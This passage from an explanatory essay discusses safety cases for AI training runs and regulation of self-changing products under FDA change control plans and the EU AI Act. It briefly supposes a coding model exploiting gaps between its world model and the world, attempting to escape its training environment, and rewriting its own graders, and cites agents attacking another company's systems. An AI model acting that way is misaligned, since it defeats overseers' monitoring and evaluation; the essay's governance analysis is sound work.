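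Supporters can fairly reply that an imperfect world model may still give a useful limit on risk if experts can criticise its assumptions, as engineers do for bridges and aircraft. But an error in a bridge model does not usually shift the load onto the bridge's weakest point. Training can have a similar effect, because it favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits a gap between the world model and the world.

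Later results mostly cover smaller systems. Amin's kernel for self-changing programs and the reasoning tool in Safin-1.5 both produce proofs that a machine can check, but neither has a world model that includes the users of an AI system.

### Safety cases for a training run

A safety case makes a less ambitious claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement, as long as readers can see how each piece supports the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, and OpenAI applied it to training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

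A case for starting a training run differs from a case for releasing a model, because the finished model does not exist yet and nobody can test it. For the coding model, the developers might argue that

- the training environment gives the model no access to outside systems
- monitoring would detect an attempt to get out
- staff could stop the run before such an attempt caused serious harm
- the model cannot change its graders
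- no one will use the finished model before it passes the gate.

The attack by agents on another company's systems in July is evidence against assuming the first of these. If the developers are 95% sure of each claim and the argument needs all five, they can be only about 75% sure of the conclusion in the worst case, because the five 5% doubts may add up to 25%. They can be more confident if some claims back up others. For example, reliable monitoring reduces the harm from a leak in the training environment.

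In a recursive loop, a safety case also goes out of date. Luo and colleagues recommend recording, for each generation, which checks people ran on which versions of its components. When a component changes, every check that depended on it should count as stale. If the coding model's next version rewrites the graders, a claim about the old graders no longer supports the safety case, even if it was well founded.

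Company frameworks need not cover this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A version that only wrote tasks and graders for its successor might therefore receive less scrutiny under this framework, although its errors could reach the public through that successor. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, it added that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

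### Rules for products that keep changing

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can seek advance approval for changes to it by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission for each one.

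For example, a plan for software that reads chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners. It could require each new version to detect at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a test set not used in training. Authorisation would mean that a regulator has reviewed this kind of change and the test for it, not that every future version will be safe.

The law also guards against bio-creep between products. Manufacturers can often get a device approved by showing it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare their product with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not with a later version changed under the plan.

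The procedure suits narrow loops. A company could write such a plan for retraining a model every month on new data with the same method and test. It could not easily do so for the coding model, because each version writes new tasks and graders, and the plan would have to describe changes that nobody has thought of yet. The company could still limit the plan to changes that do not alter the gate or its tests.

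Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a test, so compliance would not be the kind of certificate that a statistical gate provides.

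The rule is also narrower than the term "feedback loop" suggests. In the example, the coding model learns from its predecessor's tasks before release. If its weights then stay fixed, it does not continue to learn once on the market, so the rule does not cover the loop that produced it. The rule would more clearly cover software that keeps retraining itself on its own decisions about job applicants, because the Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk.

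For systems that keep learning, Article 43 has a rule similar to the American one. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will need a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial. The recruitment company could therefore document in advance that it will retrain its system monthly with a fixed method. If the system began to write its own training tasks and graders, the company would have to show that the original documents covered this, or have the system assessed again.
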